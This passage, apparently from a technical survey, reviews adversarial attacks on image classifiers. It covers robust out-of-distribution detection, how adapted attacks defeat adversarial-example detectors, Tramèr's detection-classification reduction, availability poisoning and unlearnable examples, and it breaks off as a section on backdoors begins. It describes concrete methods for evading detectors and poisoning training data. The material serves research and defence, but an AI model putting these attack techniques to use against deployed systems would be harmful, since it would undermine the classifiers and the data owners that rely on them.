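ATD also did worse here than in its original test, partly because the original version's robust classifier had been trained on extra images. When Lyons Keenan and colleagues gave both methods extra data and a slightly different network, HALO's lead with both sides attacked nearly disappeared, with HALO scoring 0.608 and ATD rising to 0.591. Without MNIST, HALO still led by 0.591 to 0.518.

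With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, no method in the comparison reached 0.5 when both familiar and unfamiliar inputs were attacked. The comparison didn't include RODEO, whose 0.647 comes from a test with different unfamiliar datasets, so the results don't show whether RODEO would do better than HALO.

*Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Chang and Chen, 2025) reports a much higher figure, an average AUROC of 0.948 on CIFAR-10 over clean images and five attacks at 8/255. The method needs no outliers. It maps features onto two curved spaces and trains the network so that small changes to its weights barely affect the loss. But the 0.948 is not comparable with the figures for HALO or RODEO, because the attacks seem much weaker, as they were in the original test of OSAD. They come from a standard toolbox for attacking classifiers, and an undefended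 Mahalanobis detector still scored 0.736 under the toolbox's PGD. In Azizmalayeri and colleagues' test, such a detector fell to 0.000, though the networks differ.

### Smoothing the detector's score

All of these defences require training a network. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, instead add a defence called ROSS to a network that is already trained. ROSS makes 25 noisy copies of an image, scores each with an existing detector and takes the median *m*. It also measures how much the scores vary, using their median distance *d* from *m*. The final score is

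$$\min(m,\tau) + \max(0,\,m-\tau)\Big(1+\frac{\lambda}{d}\Big)$$

The threshold τ is the value that 95% of familiar images exceed. Images above it get a larger bonus if their scores are stable, because noise tends to change the scores of unfamiliar images more. With λ = 0.05, an image whose median is 0.2 above τ gains 0.4 if *d* is 0.05, but only 0.22 if *d* is 0.5. Images below the threshold get no bonus, since some very unfamiliar images have low but stable scores.

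The best version of ROSS uses a detector based on the distance to the boundaries between classes. On CIFAR-10 with an attack budget of 8/255, it scored 0.591 when PGD attacked the familiar images and 0.588 when PGD attacked the unfamiliar ones. Without ROSS, the same detector scored 0.355 and 0.179. HALO scored 0.778 and 0.796 on the same six unfamiliar datasets with the same budget and number of steps, so adversarial training is still clearly better. Stoica and colleagues report no results for attacks on familiar and unfamiliar images at once.

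More noise makes ROSS more robust up to a point, but less accurate on clean images. In a version based on the spread of the class probabilities, the AUROC at σ = 0.025 was 0.912 without an attack and 0.189 with the unfamiliar images attacked. These figures were 0.847 and 0.543 at σ = 0.1, and 0.588 and 0.505 at σ = 0.25.

Unlike randomized smoothing of a classifier, ROSS has no certified radius, so the evidence for its robustness depends on the strength of the attacks used to test it. The main attacks targeted the underlying detector's score rather than the ROSS score. Stoica and colleagues also attacked ROSS itself by averaging gradients over random noise, which lowered AUROC by about 3 points less than the main attacks did. They ran that attack only at 4/255 and with five noisy copies, so a stronger attack on the full method might lower its AUROC further.

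## Detecting adversarial examples instead of classifying them

A network that can't label an attacked photograph correctly might still detect the attack and refuse to label it. This turned out to be nearly as hard as labeling the photograph correctly, even though a detector only has to flag that something is wrong. Attackers who take a detector into account usually get past it. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that any detector robust to changes of size ε can in principle be turned into a classifier robust to changes of size ε/2.

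### Are adversarial examples unfamiliar inputs?

Early work on detection assumed that adversarial examples differ measurably from natural images. Reuben Feinman and colleagues, who proposed two of the first detectors, argued that adversarial examples come from a different distribution than natural images. Kindermans and Staats' experiment with drawings of curves supports this view, because attacks confined to genuine drawings had little effect.

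Chen and colleagues hold the opposite view, that a slightly altered picture still belongs to its class and to the training distribution, and that a detector should therefore accept it.

The two positions partly address different questions, since a slightly altered photograph of a ship can lie outside the set of natural images and still show a ship. Whether a system should reject it depends on the consequences of a refusal. A website can pass a rejected upload to a human moderator, but a car that ignores every altered stop sign is dangerous. Most research on detection compromises by requiring the system to label the unaltered photograph correctly, while accepting either the right label or a refusal for altered versions.

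In some tasks, adversarial inputs don't look unfamiliar. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) uses fully homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on encrypted data, to construct one such learning task. The attacker's inputs cause many errors in any model the defender can train, and the defender cannot tell them apart from ordinary data, even with more computing power than the attacker. The task is artificial, so it isn't evidence about photographs, but it rules out a proof that adversarial inputs are detectable in every task.

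### Ten broken detectors

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven recent papers. The detectors relied on four kinds of signal:

- **A trained detector (three):** a second network, or an extra class in the original one, learns to recognise attacked images.
- **Principal components (three):** these methods describe images, or a network's internal values, by their main directions of variation. They then look for unusual values or discard the minor directions.
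- **Statistical tests (two):** one compares whole sets of images, and the other checks whether an image's features lie close to those of training images with the same label.
- **Disturbance (two):** one method switches off random units in the network, a technique known as dropout, and measures how much the predictions vary. The other blurs the image before classifying it.

Carlini and Wagner first attacked the classifier without considering the detector. Their attack looks for the smallest change, in the L2 norm, that produces a chosen wrong label. Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their developers had believed, often because the developers had tested them with weaker attacks. One detector that caught 99% of simple attacks caught only 81% of Carlini and Wagner's, while rejecting 28% of clean images.

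Some of the signals were artifacts of the dataset rather than properties of adversarial examples. One principal-component detector worked on MNIST only because the borders of the digit images are almost always black, and attacks left faint marks there. On CIFAR-10 it found no difference between attacked and clean images. The detector based on features failed on CIFAR-10 because, in 80% of cases, the attacked image looked more typical of its new label than the original image had looked of its own.

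Carlini and Wagner then attacked each classifier and detector together. For detectors that are separate networks, they combined the two into one classifier with an extra class for "adversarial". If *Z<sub>i</sub>* are the logits for the *N* ordinary classes, and *D* is positive when the detector flags an image, the combined logits are

$$G(x)_i = \begin{cases} Z_i(x) & i \le N \\ \big(D(x)+1\big)\,\max_j Z_j(x) & i = N+1 \end{cases}$$

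As long as the largest ordinary logit is positive, *G* outputs the extra class exactly when the detector flags the image. An attack that makes *G* output a wrong ordinary class therefore fools both the classifier and the detector. The table shows how much the attacker had to change an image, on average, to get past some of the defences.

| Defence | MNIST (L2 change) | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.05 | Baseline |
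| Extra class for attacked images | 2.26 | Less than 5% more |
| Second network that sees the image | 2.31 | Less than 5% more |
| Second network that sees internal layers | Not designed for MNIST | 34% more |
| Closeness to training features | 3.81 | Ineffective even without an adapted attack |
| Dropout | 3.68 | About five times as much |

Of the ten detectors, dropout forced the attacker to make the largest changes to CIFAR-10 images, and Carlini and Wagner consider it the most effective overall. On MNIST, the feature-based detector did slightly better than dropout. People could begin to notice the changes to the digits, but the changes to the CIFAR-10 photographs remained invisible even with dropout.

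Their first attack on dropout failed. The detector still caught 60% of the images, so dropout would have looked like a working defence if they had stopped there. The attack's search worked badly because the detector's score depends on softmax probabilities, which vary over several orders of magnitude. So they fixed several random versions of the network and looked for one image that would fool them all, which succeeded 98% of the time. Such an image needs a larger change, for much the same reason that an image meant to fool a network the attacker has never seen does.

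*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts how researchers later used similar adapted attacks to break all thirteen defences in a group published between 2018 and 2020. Some evaluations also had simpler flaws. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025) points out that the original test set for AmI, a detector from 2018, contained only adversarial examples, so a detector that rejected every image would have got a perfect score.

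### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr's proof explains why detection should be hard. Suppose a detector is robust on our photograph of a ship at ε = 8/255. It labels the photograph "ship", and it either labels "ship" or rejects every image within 8/255 of it. Now suppose an attacker changes the photograph by at most 4/255. The following procedure always recovers the right label:

1. Run the detector on the attacked image. If it gives a label, return that label.
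2. If it rejects the image, search all images within 4/255 of the attacked one for any that the detector accepts, and return the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

If the first step returns a label, it must be "ship", because the attacked image is well within 8/255 of the original. Any image the search finds in the second step is within 4/255 of the attacked image, which is within 4/255 of the original. By the triangle inequality, that image is at most 8/255 from the original, so if the detector accepts it, the label is again "ship". The procedure never reaches the third step, because the original photograph is within the search area and the detector accepts it.

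The same argument works for every photograph on which the detector is robust, and for any measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality. So if a detector is robust on 75% of photographs at ε, the procedure gives a classifier with at least 75% robust accuracy at ε/2. Tramèr compares this result to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct about half as many by choosing the nearest valid message.

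The classifier is impractical because of the search in the second step. The region that a neural network accepts can have a very complicated shape, so a search that follows gradients may miss an accepted image, and checking every possibility would take far too long. But the classifier needs no more training data than the detector did, since it only runs the trained detector many times.

Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects any image if the classifier gives a different label to some other image within ε/2 of it. This also rejects clean photographs that lie close to a boundary, so the detector's accuracy on clean images can be as low as the original classifier's robust accuracy.

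### Detector claims that imply too much

The reduction lets researchers check a new detector by comparing its claimed robust accuracy with that of the best robust classifiers at half the perturbation budget. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors this way, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed. For example, one CIFAR-10 detector was claimed to have at least 75% robust accuracy against L2 changes of 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%.

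The results for the Mahalanobis detector implied a robust accuracy of at least 81% at an L∞ budget of 10/255, while the best classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached 59%. That would be remarkable even today, when the best networks score about 75% at the smaller budget of 8/255. Another detector reportedly withstood L2 changes of 8.9 on MNIST, larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit.

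Most of these claims came from tests against fixed attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector. The check could have cast doubt on them before anyone designed a better attack. It can't confirm that a claim is right, though, because even a modest claim can be wrong.

The implied classifier is allowed unlimited computation, but the evidence suggests that robust classifiers lack data rather than computation. Adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 *training* images, and the implied classifier gets its extra computation only after training. Tramèr concedes that nobody has ruled out a shortage of computation. An extraordinary detector claim could therefore be true, but its developers would also have made an unreported breakthrough in classification.

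Certified defences fit the theory closely. Tramèr cites a classifier with 39% certified accuracy against perturbations of up to 4/255 and a detector with 37% at up to 8/255. Letting a defence refuse inputs seems to roughly double the perturbation size it can handle at a given accuracy, which is useful but much less than was claimed for early detectors.

The proof does not cover adversarial patches, where the attacker changes one small area of the picture as much as they like, because the usual measure of a patch's size, the number of adjacent pixels it covers, doesn't obey the triangle inequality. Results for patch detectors are mixed. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) adapted attacks to several defences, and the adapted attacks easily bypassed one detector, SAC, but left another, PAD, largely unaffected.

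### Abstaining after seeing the test set

In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) prove a guarantee that holds even when the attacker has full knowledge of the classifier and can submit any inputs, however much they have been changed. The guarantee requires that the learner can decline to classify some inputs, and that it sees the whole unlabeled test set before choosing which ones to reject.

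Seeing the test set matters because an attacker who finds a single error can submit it thousands of times. A detector fixed in advance would accept every copy, but a learner that sees all the inputs together can notice the suspicious cluster. Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows for two classes:

1. Choose a class of possible classifiers, and find one, *h*, that makes no errors on the training data.
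2. Look for a rival in the same class that agrees with *h* on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the test set, not counting inputs already rejected.
3. If there is one, reject every input on which the two disagree and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

Rejectron assumes that the true labelling rule belongs to the chosen class. The true rule agrees with *h* on the training data, so it is always a possible rival. If *h* still mislabelled more than a share ε of the test set, the search would find a rival and continue, so when it stops, the share of errors is at most ε. Rejectron also never rejects a training example, which makes it unlikely to reject many new examples from the same source.

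With *n* training examples and *n* test inputs, the share of errors and the share of ordinary inputs rejected are both at most

$$\epsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n}+\frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here *d* is the VC dimension of the class, a measure of its flexibility: the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way. For *d* = 10 and *n* = 50,000, the bound is about 8%. But even linear classifiers on CIFAR-10 pixels have a VC dimension of 3,073, and for them the bound at *n* = 50,000 is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Getting it down to 10% would take about 15 million training examples and as many test inputs.

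Goldwasser and colleagues prove that in the worst case any method needs on the order of *d*/ε² training examples and as many test inputs, while ordinary learning needs only about *d*/ε training examples. Their method also needs a procedure that always finds the classifier with the fewest errors, which nobody has for neural networks. The guarantee limits rejections only for ordinary inputs, so if the test inputs are all unlike the training data, the learner may reject every one.

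This is consistent with Tramèr's result, which applies to detectors fixed before the test. The guarantee still holds under a mild form of data poisoning, in which the attacker adds correctly labelled examples to the training set but leaves the original ones in place.

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simpler version, URejectron, on handwritten letters. It trains a model to tell training inputs from test inputs and rejects inputs that clearly belong to the test set. The attacker took one misclassified image of each letter and made 3,000 near-identical copies. URejectron kept both errors and rejections of ordinary letters low. SelectiveNet, which decides what to reject without seeing the test set, had an error rate of 0.02% on ordinary letters and 76.78% under this attack.

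URejectron has not worked well with deep networks and small perturbations. *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning* (2021) found that URejectron rejected every slightly brightened image of a road sign, even though the classifier still labelled those images correctly. In *Two Heads are Better than One*, Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) attacked it on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255 and measured a robust accuracy of 14.5%, counting refusals of altered images as successes.

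Palumbo and colleagues' own method did much better, at 73.9%. It trains adversarially on the training images and the unlabelled test images, then rejects any image whose predicted label changes within a quarter of the attack budget. This approximates Tramèr's construction of a detector from a classifier, and the result is below the 79% ceiling that his check implied at the time. Nearly all the benefit came from rejection, since accuracy fell to 51.6% without it but only to 72.5% when the test images were left out of training.

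The attacker in that test had to develop attacks on substitute networks, because the defender trains the final network with secret random choices. When attackers had access to the network itself, an adversarially trained network with a rejection option scored 63.4% in Palumbo and colleagues' main comparison and 45.8% in a separate comparison of attacks. Secrecy may therefore account for some of the 73.9%.

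### Adapted attacks in 2026

Simple detectors still fail against attackers who know about them. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) attacked several on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255, with each detector set to reject about 5% of clean images. Detectors based on confidence, all the logits together, Mahalanobis distance and internal activations accepted between 98% and 100% of the attacked images that fooled the classifier.

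Vashagh and Razavi-Far's own detector accepted 57% of the attacked images. It uses a second network, the verifier, which starts as a copy of the classifier and trains on attacks designed to fool both. The detector rejects an image if the verifier gives the classifier's label too low a probability. Without the training on attacks, the detector accepted 99.8% of the attacked images. Vashagh and Razavi-Far also used patterns of internal activation to design harder training attacks, but the verifier detected attacks slightly better when its training didn't use these patterns.

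The verifier is, in effect, an adversarially trained classifier that checks an ordinary classifier's predictions, so its partial success fits Tramèr's finding that robust detection and robust classification go together. It also has the usual weaknesses of adversarial training. Its accuracy on clean images was 85.7%, compared with 93.4% for the ordinary classifier, and it accepted 95.6% of images from an L2 attack. That attack could make larger changes, though, since its budget was 3.0 and an L∞ change of 8/255 has an L2 length of at most 1.74.

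A detector can also look for signs of the attacker's search instead of signs in the image. Someone without access to a network's weights often has to submit many similar images to find one that works, and a stateful detector watches for such sequences. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that an attack adapted to its detector succeeded only by adding a large amount of noise. Stateful detectors can't stop attackers who can search on their own copy of the network.

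## Adversarial examples used as poisoned training data

Adversarial examples can also ruin a network that trains on them. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) attacked every CIFAR-10 training image with PGD, kept the original labels and trained a new network on the result. The new network labelled only 6.25% of clean test images correctly, worse than random guessing, although the attack had changed no colour value by more than 8/255. Adversarial training, a defence developed against evasion, prevents most of this damage, though newer poisons resist it better.

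### Replacing the poisoning problem with an evasion attack

In this kind of availability poisoning, the attacker can slightly change every training image but doesn't know the new network's design, starting weights or training procedure. The attacker may be trying to protect the images. A social media company, for instance, could alter its users' photographs before publishing them, so that anyone who scrapes them gets useless training data.

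Written out in full, the attacker's problem has two levels:

$$\max_{\delta\in S}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(\theta(\delta),x,y)\big]\quad\text{where}\quad \theta(\delta)\in\arg\min_\theta\sum_i L(\theta,\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i)$$

In the right-hand part, the victim trains the network, finding the weights θ(δ) that best fit the altered images. In the left-hand part, the attacker chooses the changes δ that make those weights perform as badly as possible on clean images. Solving this exactly is infeasible for a neural network, because each gradient step on δ would require running the whole training and then backpropagating through it. One earlier approximation took five to seven days on a graphics processor, even for simple datasets.

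Fowl and colleagues drop the inner problem. They train one network on clean data, freeze its weights θ*, and solve

$$\max_{\delta\in S}\;\sum_i L(\theta^*,\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i)$$

"Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons" uses an ordinary evasion attack on each training image. It also tests a class-targeted version, which pushes all the images of one class towards the same wrong class. For CIFAR-10, the wrong class was three places further along the class list, wrapping around at the end, so PGD altered ships to look like automobiles to the frozen network, but the images kept the label "ship".

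Adversarial training also uses attacked images with their correct labels, but it keeps recomputing the attacks, so the network can't learn to rely on any fixed pattern. Fowl and colleagues compute the changes only once, against a different network.

### Damage on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and faces

A ResNet-18 trained on clean CIFAR-10 images reached 94.56% accuracy. Adding random noise to the training images, with the same limit of 8/255 as the poisons, lowered accuracy to 90.52%. The most effective earlier poison in the comparison, the "unlearnable examples" of Hanxun Huang and colleagues, lowered it to 19.85%, and adversarial examples lowered it to 6.25%. Four other network designs trained on the same adversarial examples reached between 6% and 11%.

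The poison's effect depends on the strength of the attack. Accuracy was 16.53% with 50 steps of PGD instead of 250, and 76.35% with the single-step fast gradient sign method. Halving the perturbation budget to 4/255 gave an accuracy of 40.14%.

On ImageNet, the untargeted attack lowered accuracy from 66.56% to 36.63%, while the class-targeted one lowered it to 1.45%. Even with a budget of 4/255, the class-targeted attack lowered accuracy to 3.57%. Fowl and colleagues think the untargeted attack is weaker here because it pushes images from many of the 1,000 classes towards the same few. The added patterns are then poor predictors of an image's label, so the new network doesn't learn to use them.

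### Features that predict well but break easily

The new network does learn from the poisoned images. It labels 99.99% of them correctly, but only 6.16% of the same training images without the changes. To this network, the clean images act as adversarial examples.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, offer an explanation. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still agrees after the worst permitted change:

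$$\text{useful: }\;\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]>0\qquad\qquad \text{robustly useful: }\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in S}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0$$

Suppose that for a feature *f*, *y f*(*x*) averages 0.3 and an attacker can lower it by 0.5 on any image. The feature helps classify clean images, but under attack the average falls to −0.2, which indicates the wrong class. Ordinary training selects features only for their usefulness, so networks learn fragile features along with robust ones. In this account, many adversarial examples work by changing fragile features that help classify clean images.

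To test this, Ilyas and colleagues took training images, used an attack to make an ordinary network assign each one a chosen wrong class, and then *relabelled* each image with that class. To a person, every label in the new training set looks wrong. They trained a new network on it in the ordinary way and tested it on clean images with the usual labels:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
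|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked towards a random class, relabelled | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked towards a fixed class for each original class, relabelled | 43.7% | 64.4% |

When the target class is random, the visible object is unrelated to the label, so nearly all of the 63.3% accuracy must come from the tiny changes. Gabriel Goh found that traces of robust features in these images account for a small part of it. Fixed targets make the test harder, because the visible object predicts the training label, but that same association gives the wrong class in testing. A network that learned only from visible objects would do worse than guessing, yet this one reached 43.7% accuracy.

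Fowl and colleagues' poison amounts to the same experiment, except that the images keep their original labels. A ship altered towards "automobile" contains fragile automobile features but has the label "ship", so the new network learns to treat those features as signs of a ship and then labels clean automobiles "ship". With the class-targeted attack, Fowl and colleagues found that the new network confused the same classes that the attack had paired. This systematic confusion also explains how accuracy can fall below the 10% expected from guessing.

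If the explanation is right, correcting the labels should repair the training set. Fowl and colleagues replaced each label with the frozen network's output for the altered image. Accuracy rose from 6.25% to 75.69% when they used the full set of probabilities, and to 78.98% when they used a single label for each image. A victim can't correct the labels this way, because it requires a network trained on the clean data.

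Some of the recovery could come from the frozen network's labels, which carry information about its class boundaries regardless of what the images show. To test this, Fowl and colleagues used the frozen network to label photographs of house numbers, then trained a new network on the labeled photographs. The new network reached 30.19% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the labels carry some useful information, but most of the benefit comes from the altered images.

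In one test, researchers started with a training set in which each image had been altered to look like a different class to a frozen network, then relabelled as that class. They removed all the photographs of cats, so the only images labelled "cat" were altered airplanes. A new network trained on the remaining images could still recognise clean photographs of cats.

Adversarial examples made to attack an adversarially trained network work poorly as poisoned training data, as expected, because adversarial training discourages a network from using fragile features. A new network trained on images altered to fool a robust ResNet-18 still reached 81.79% accuracy.

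Not every adversarial example fits this account. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that fool one network but not others, and a new network can't learn to classify clean images from them. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, call such cases adversarial bugs. They successfully repeated the relabelling experiments. They then measured how common bugs are by showing attacked images to four more networks, trained the same way from different starting weights. If those networks' outputs barely change, the attack has probably exploited a quirk of one network rather than a feature of the data.

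Against ordinary networks, a sizable share of successful attacks with small budgets were bugs, while larger budgets mostly produced changes to predictive features. Bugs are also easier to undo. Slight rotations, crops and colour changes restored the original label for 85.7% of attacked images chosen because they didn't fool other networks, compared with 4.5% of ordinary PGD examples. A new network learns little from bugs, so the bugs produced at small budgets may partly explain why Fowl and colleagues' poison is so much weaker at 4/255.

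### The attack needs nearly all the data

The poison loses most of its effect on overall accuracy when even a small part of the training set is clean. The table compares networks trained on a mixture of poisoned and clean data with networks trained on the clean part alone.

| Clean share of CIFAR-10 | Clean part alone | Clean and poisoned together |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.30% | 85.34% |
| 20% | 87.90% | 88.23% |
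| 50% | 92.48% | 92.20% |
| 80% | 93.90% | 93.65% |

This makes the method a poor way to sabotage someone else's model, since the model still reaches 85% accuracy when the attacker controls 90% of the data. The method works better for protecting data, because the poisoned images raise the accuracy of a scraper's model by at most three points over what it could reach without them.

An attacker may also need to control only one class. Fowl and colleagues altered the photographs of 50 people in a face-recognition dataset and left those of the other 10,525 unchanged. Accuracy on the 50 fell from 86% to 8%. A person who wanted this protection from face recognition would still have to make sure few unaltered photographs of them were in circulation.

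### Adversarial training as a defence

The certified defences against poisoning cover only small changes to a training set, so they don't help when an attacker alters every image. Fowl and colleagues tested seven uncertified defences against the class-targeted poison, which left an undefended ResNet-18 with 7.25% accuracy. Adversarial training raised this to 83.01%. The next best, a differential privacy method that clips the training gradients and adds noise to them, reached 24.61%. Blurring the images gave 11.94%, and adding random noise to them gave 6.55%, slightly worse than no defence.

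Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, explain why adversarial training works. If the attacker moved each image by at most ε, the clean image lies within ε of the poisoned one. Adversarial training with budget ε tries to give the right label to everything within ε of the poisoned image, and that includes the clean image. Suppose the poison raised a red value in the ship photograph from 120 to 128. Training then covers every value from 120 to 136. In symbols, with *D* as the clean distribution and *D̂* as the poisoned one:

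$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{(\hat x,y)\sim \hat D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,\hat x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

The right-hand side is the loss that adversarial training minimises, so reducing it also reduces the loss on clean images. The inequality holds for any poison within the budget, however the poison works, provided the labels are correct and the defender's budget is at least as large as the attacker's.

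The experiments agree well with the theorem. Tao and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with six poisons at 8/255, and adversarial training gave between 82.84% and 86.74% accuracy. Against a poison much like the class-targeted one, it gave 84.18%, compared with 85.18% on clean training data. Almost all of the remaining loss in accuracy therefore comes from adversarial training itself, which usually lowers accuracy even on clean data, rather than from the poison.

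Training on random noise within the same budget raised accuracy against that poison only slightly, from 15.70% with ordinary training to 17.32%, because a random change almost never points towards the clean image.

Poisoned data can do this kind of damage without exploiting fragile image features. For one of the six poisons, Tao and colleagues generated a random pattern for each class and added it to every image of that class. Ordinary training on these images gave 10.12% accuracy, apparently because the network learned the patterns and little else. Adversarial training raised accuracy to 84.57%.

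Defending with adversarial training can greatly reduce accuracy on larger images. Fowl and colleagues point out that it lowers accuracy from 76.13% to 47.91% for a ResNet-50 on clean ImageNet data. If a scraper has to accept that loss to counter the poison, the poison has still partly worked.

### Poisons aimed at adversarial training

A network trained adversarially on poisoned data may classify clean images well and still be easy to attack. In *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) designed a poison to cause this. They changed each image to *lower* the loss for its correct class, which strengthens the fragile features that already agree with the label. They call these changes hypocritical perturbations because they seem helpful.

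An example shows how this defeats the defence. Suppose a fragile feature averages 0.01 in the direction of the correct class, and the poisoner, the defender and the later evasion attacker can each shift it by up to 0.02.

- **Fowl and colleagues' kind of poison** shifts the average to −0.01. During adversarial training, the attack can move it by 0.02 either way, so its sign is unreliable and the network learns to ignore the feature.
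- **The hypocritical poison** shifts the average to 0.03. The attack in training can lower it only to 0.01, which still points to the correct class, so the network learns to rely on it. On clean test images the average is back at 0.01, and an evasion attack turns it into −0.01.

In this example, the defender needs a budget of more than 0.03 to make the network ignore the feature. If the poisoner's budget is ε, a defender's budget of 2ε is enough for any data and any poison. By the triangle inequality, every image within ε of the clean photograph is within 2ε of the poisoned one, so training with 2ε covers every change an evasion attacker with budget ε could make.

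The table shows the results for ResNet-18 networks trained adversarially on CIFAR-10. The evasion attacks used a budget of 8/255 throughout.

| Training data | Training budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8/255 | 82.17% | 46.99% |
| Fowl and colleagues' poison | 8/255 | 77.35% | 46.13% |
| Hypocritical poison | 8/255 | 88.07% | 35.44% |
| Hypocritical poison | 14/255 | 80.00% | 48.63% |

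Fowl and colleagues' poison hardly affects robustness to evasion, so adversarial training protects against both the poison and evasion. The hypocritical poison lowers robustness by 11.5 points but raises clean accuracy by almost six, so a developer who tests only on clean images would see an improvement. Training with a perturbation budget of 14/255 repairs the damage, but the developer has to suspect the poison first, and finding a suitable budget takes several rounds of slow training.

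### Unlearnable data in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now call most poisons of this kind unlearnable examples, however they are made, and usually present them as protection against scraping. The main question is whether a model can still learn from the protected images if someone scrapes them.

In *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested ten poisons on CIFAR-10 against adversarial training with four budgets. Every poison had a budget of 8/255. The table shows three of the poisons. SEM is an earlier poison designed to resist adversarial training, and MI-UE is Zhu and colleagues' own.

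| Clean accuracy after training | Ordinary | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 94.45% | 91.95% | 89.77% | 87.54% | 85.10% |
| Fowl and colleagues | 11.21% | 22.48% | 88.14% | 85.48% | 82.70% |
| SEM | 14.78% | 19.41% | 29.77% | 86.82% | 85.99% |
| MI-UE | 9.95% | 17.39% | 31.79% | 45.55% | 70.56% |

Adversarial training with half the attacker's budget is enough to defend against Fowl and colleagues' poison, and it gives higher accuracy than training with the full budget because it does less harm to performance on clean images. MI-UE still lowers accuracy substantially at 8/255, where the theorem applies. The theorem bounds the loss on clean images by the adversarial training loss, so the guarantee is weak if that training loss stays high or the network does not generalise.

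MI-UE alters images so that a network's internal features become nearly identical within each class and different between classes. Zhu and colleagues based it on their proposal that unlearnable data work by reducing the mutual information between a network's features for clean and poisoned images, meaning how much one reveals about the other. Across the poisons they tested, larger reductions went with larger losses of accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.78, which is suggestive but doesn't show that the reductions cause the losses. They dispute the usual explanation, that the added patterns are a shortcut simple enough for a linear classifier to use. Linear classifiers trained on such data still reach over 30% accuracy, while deep networks fall to about 10%, and one effective poison is harder to separate linearly than clean images are.

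*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports that a model adversarially trained on its poisoned data reaches 74.5% accuracy, 21.5% lower than with the original data. The figure for the original data seems to come from ordinary training, so much of the gap is probably the drop in accuracy that adversarial training usually causes.

Scrapers can also use defences that take less computation. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, JPEG compression of the training images raised accuracy on MI-UE data to between 78% and 85%, depending on its strength, and cleaning the images with a diffusion model raised it to 86.18%. Unlike an evasion attacker, a data owner can't adapt to these defences, because the scraper chooses one after the images are public.

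Starting from a pretrained network can also weaken the protection. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. With Huang and colleagues' unlearnable version of CIFAR-10, it reached 61.82% accuracy, compared with 16.42% for a network trained from scratch. Another poison, TUE, lost nearly all its effect on the pretrained network, which reached 82.72%, compared with 84.10% on clean data.

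Li and colleagues' own poison, BAIT, held the same pretrained network to 14.40% accuracy. It uses one pattern per class and makes each pattern strong enough to shift the network's predictions for images of other classes towards that pattern's label, so that the pattern outweighs what the network has already learned about the object. BAIT also withstood moderate JPEG compression. Accuracy was only 27.48% at quality 20, and rose to 68.08% at quality 10, which visibly damages the pictures.

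The newest countermeasure adapts the idea behind adversarial training to search over image edits instead of small pixel changes. In *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026) first train a network on the protected images until it depends on the added patterns. They then use gradients to find combinations of up to 18 operations, such as shearing and blurring, that raise this network's loss the most without changing the picture too much. A new ResNet-18 trained with these edits reached 80.0% accuracy on Huang and colleagues' unlearnable data and 85.88% on another protected version of CIFAR-10, compared with 77.29% and 80.28% for randomly chosen edits. But random edits worked better than the learned ones on two poisons not used in the search, and the tests did not include MI-UE or BAIT.

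## Adversarial training against backdoors

Adversarial training removes some backdoors and makes others more reliable. It works against most availability poisoning, which changes each pixel only slightly, but a backdoor trigger such as a yellow square may change a few pixels by far more than 8/255. The outcome depends on the trigger, the kind of change the network trains against, and whether the poisoned images have false labels.

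### A sticker that robust networks learn more readily

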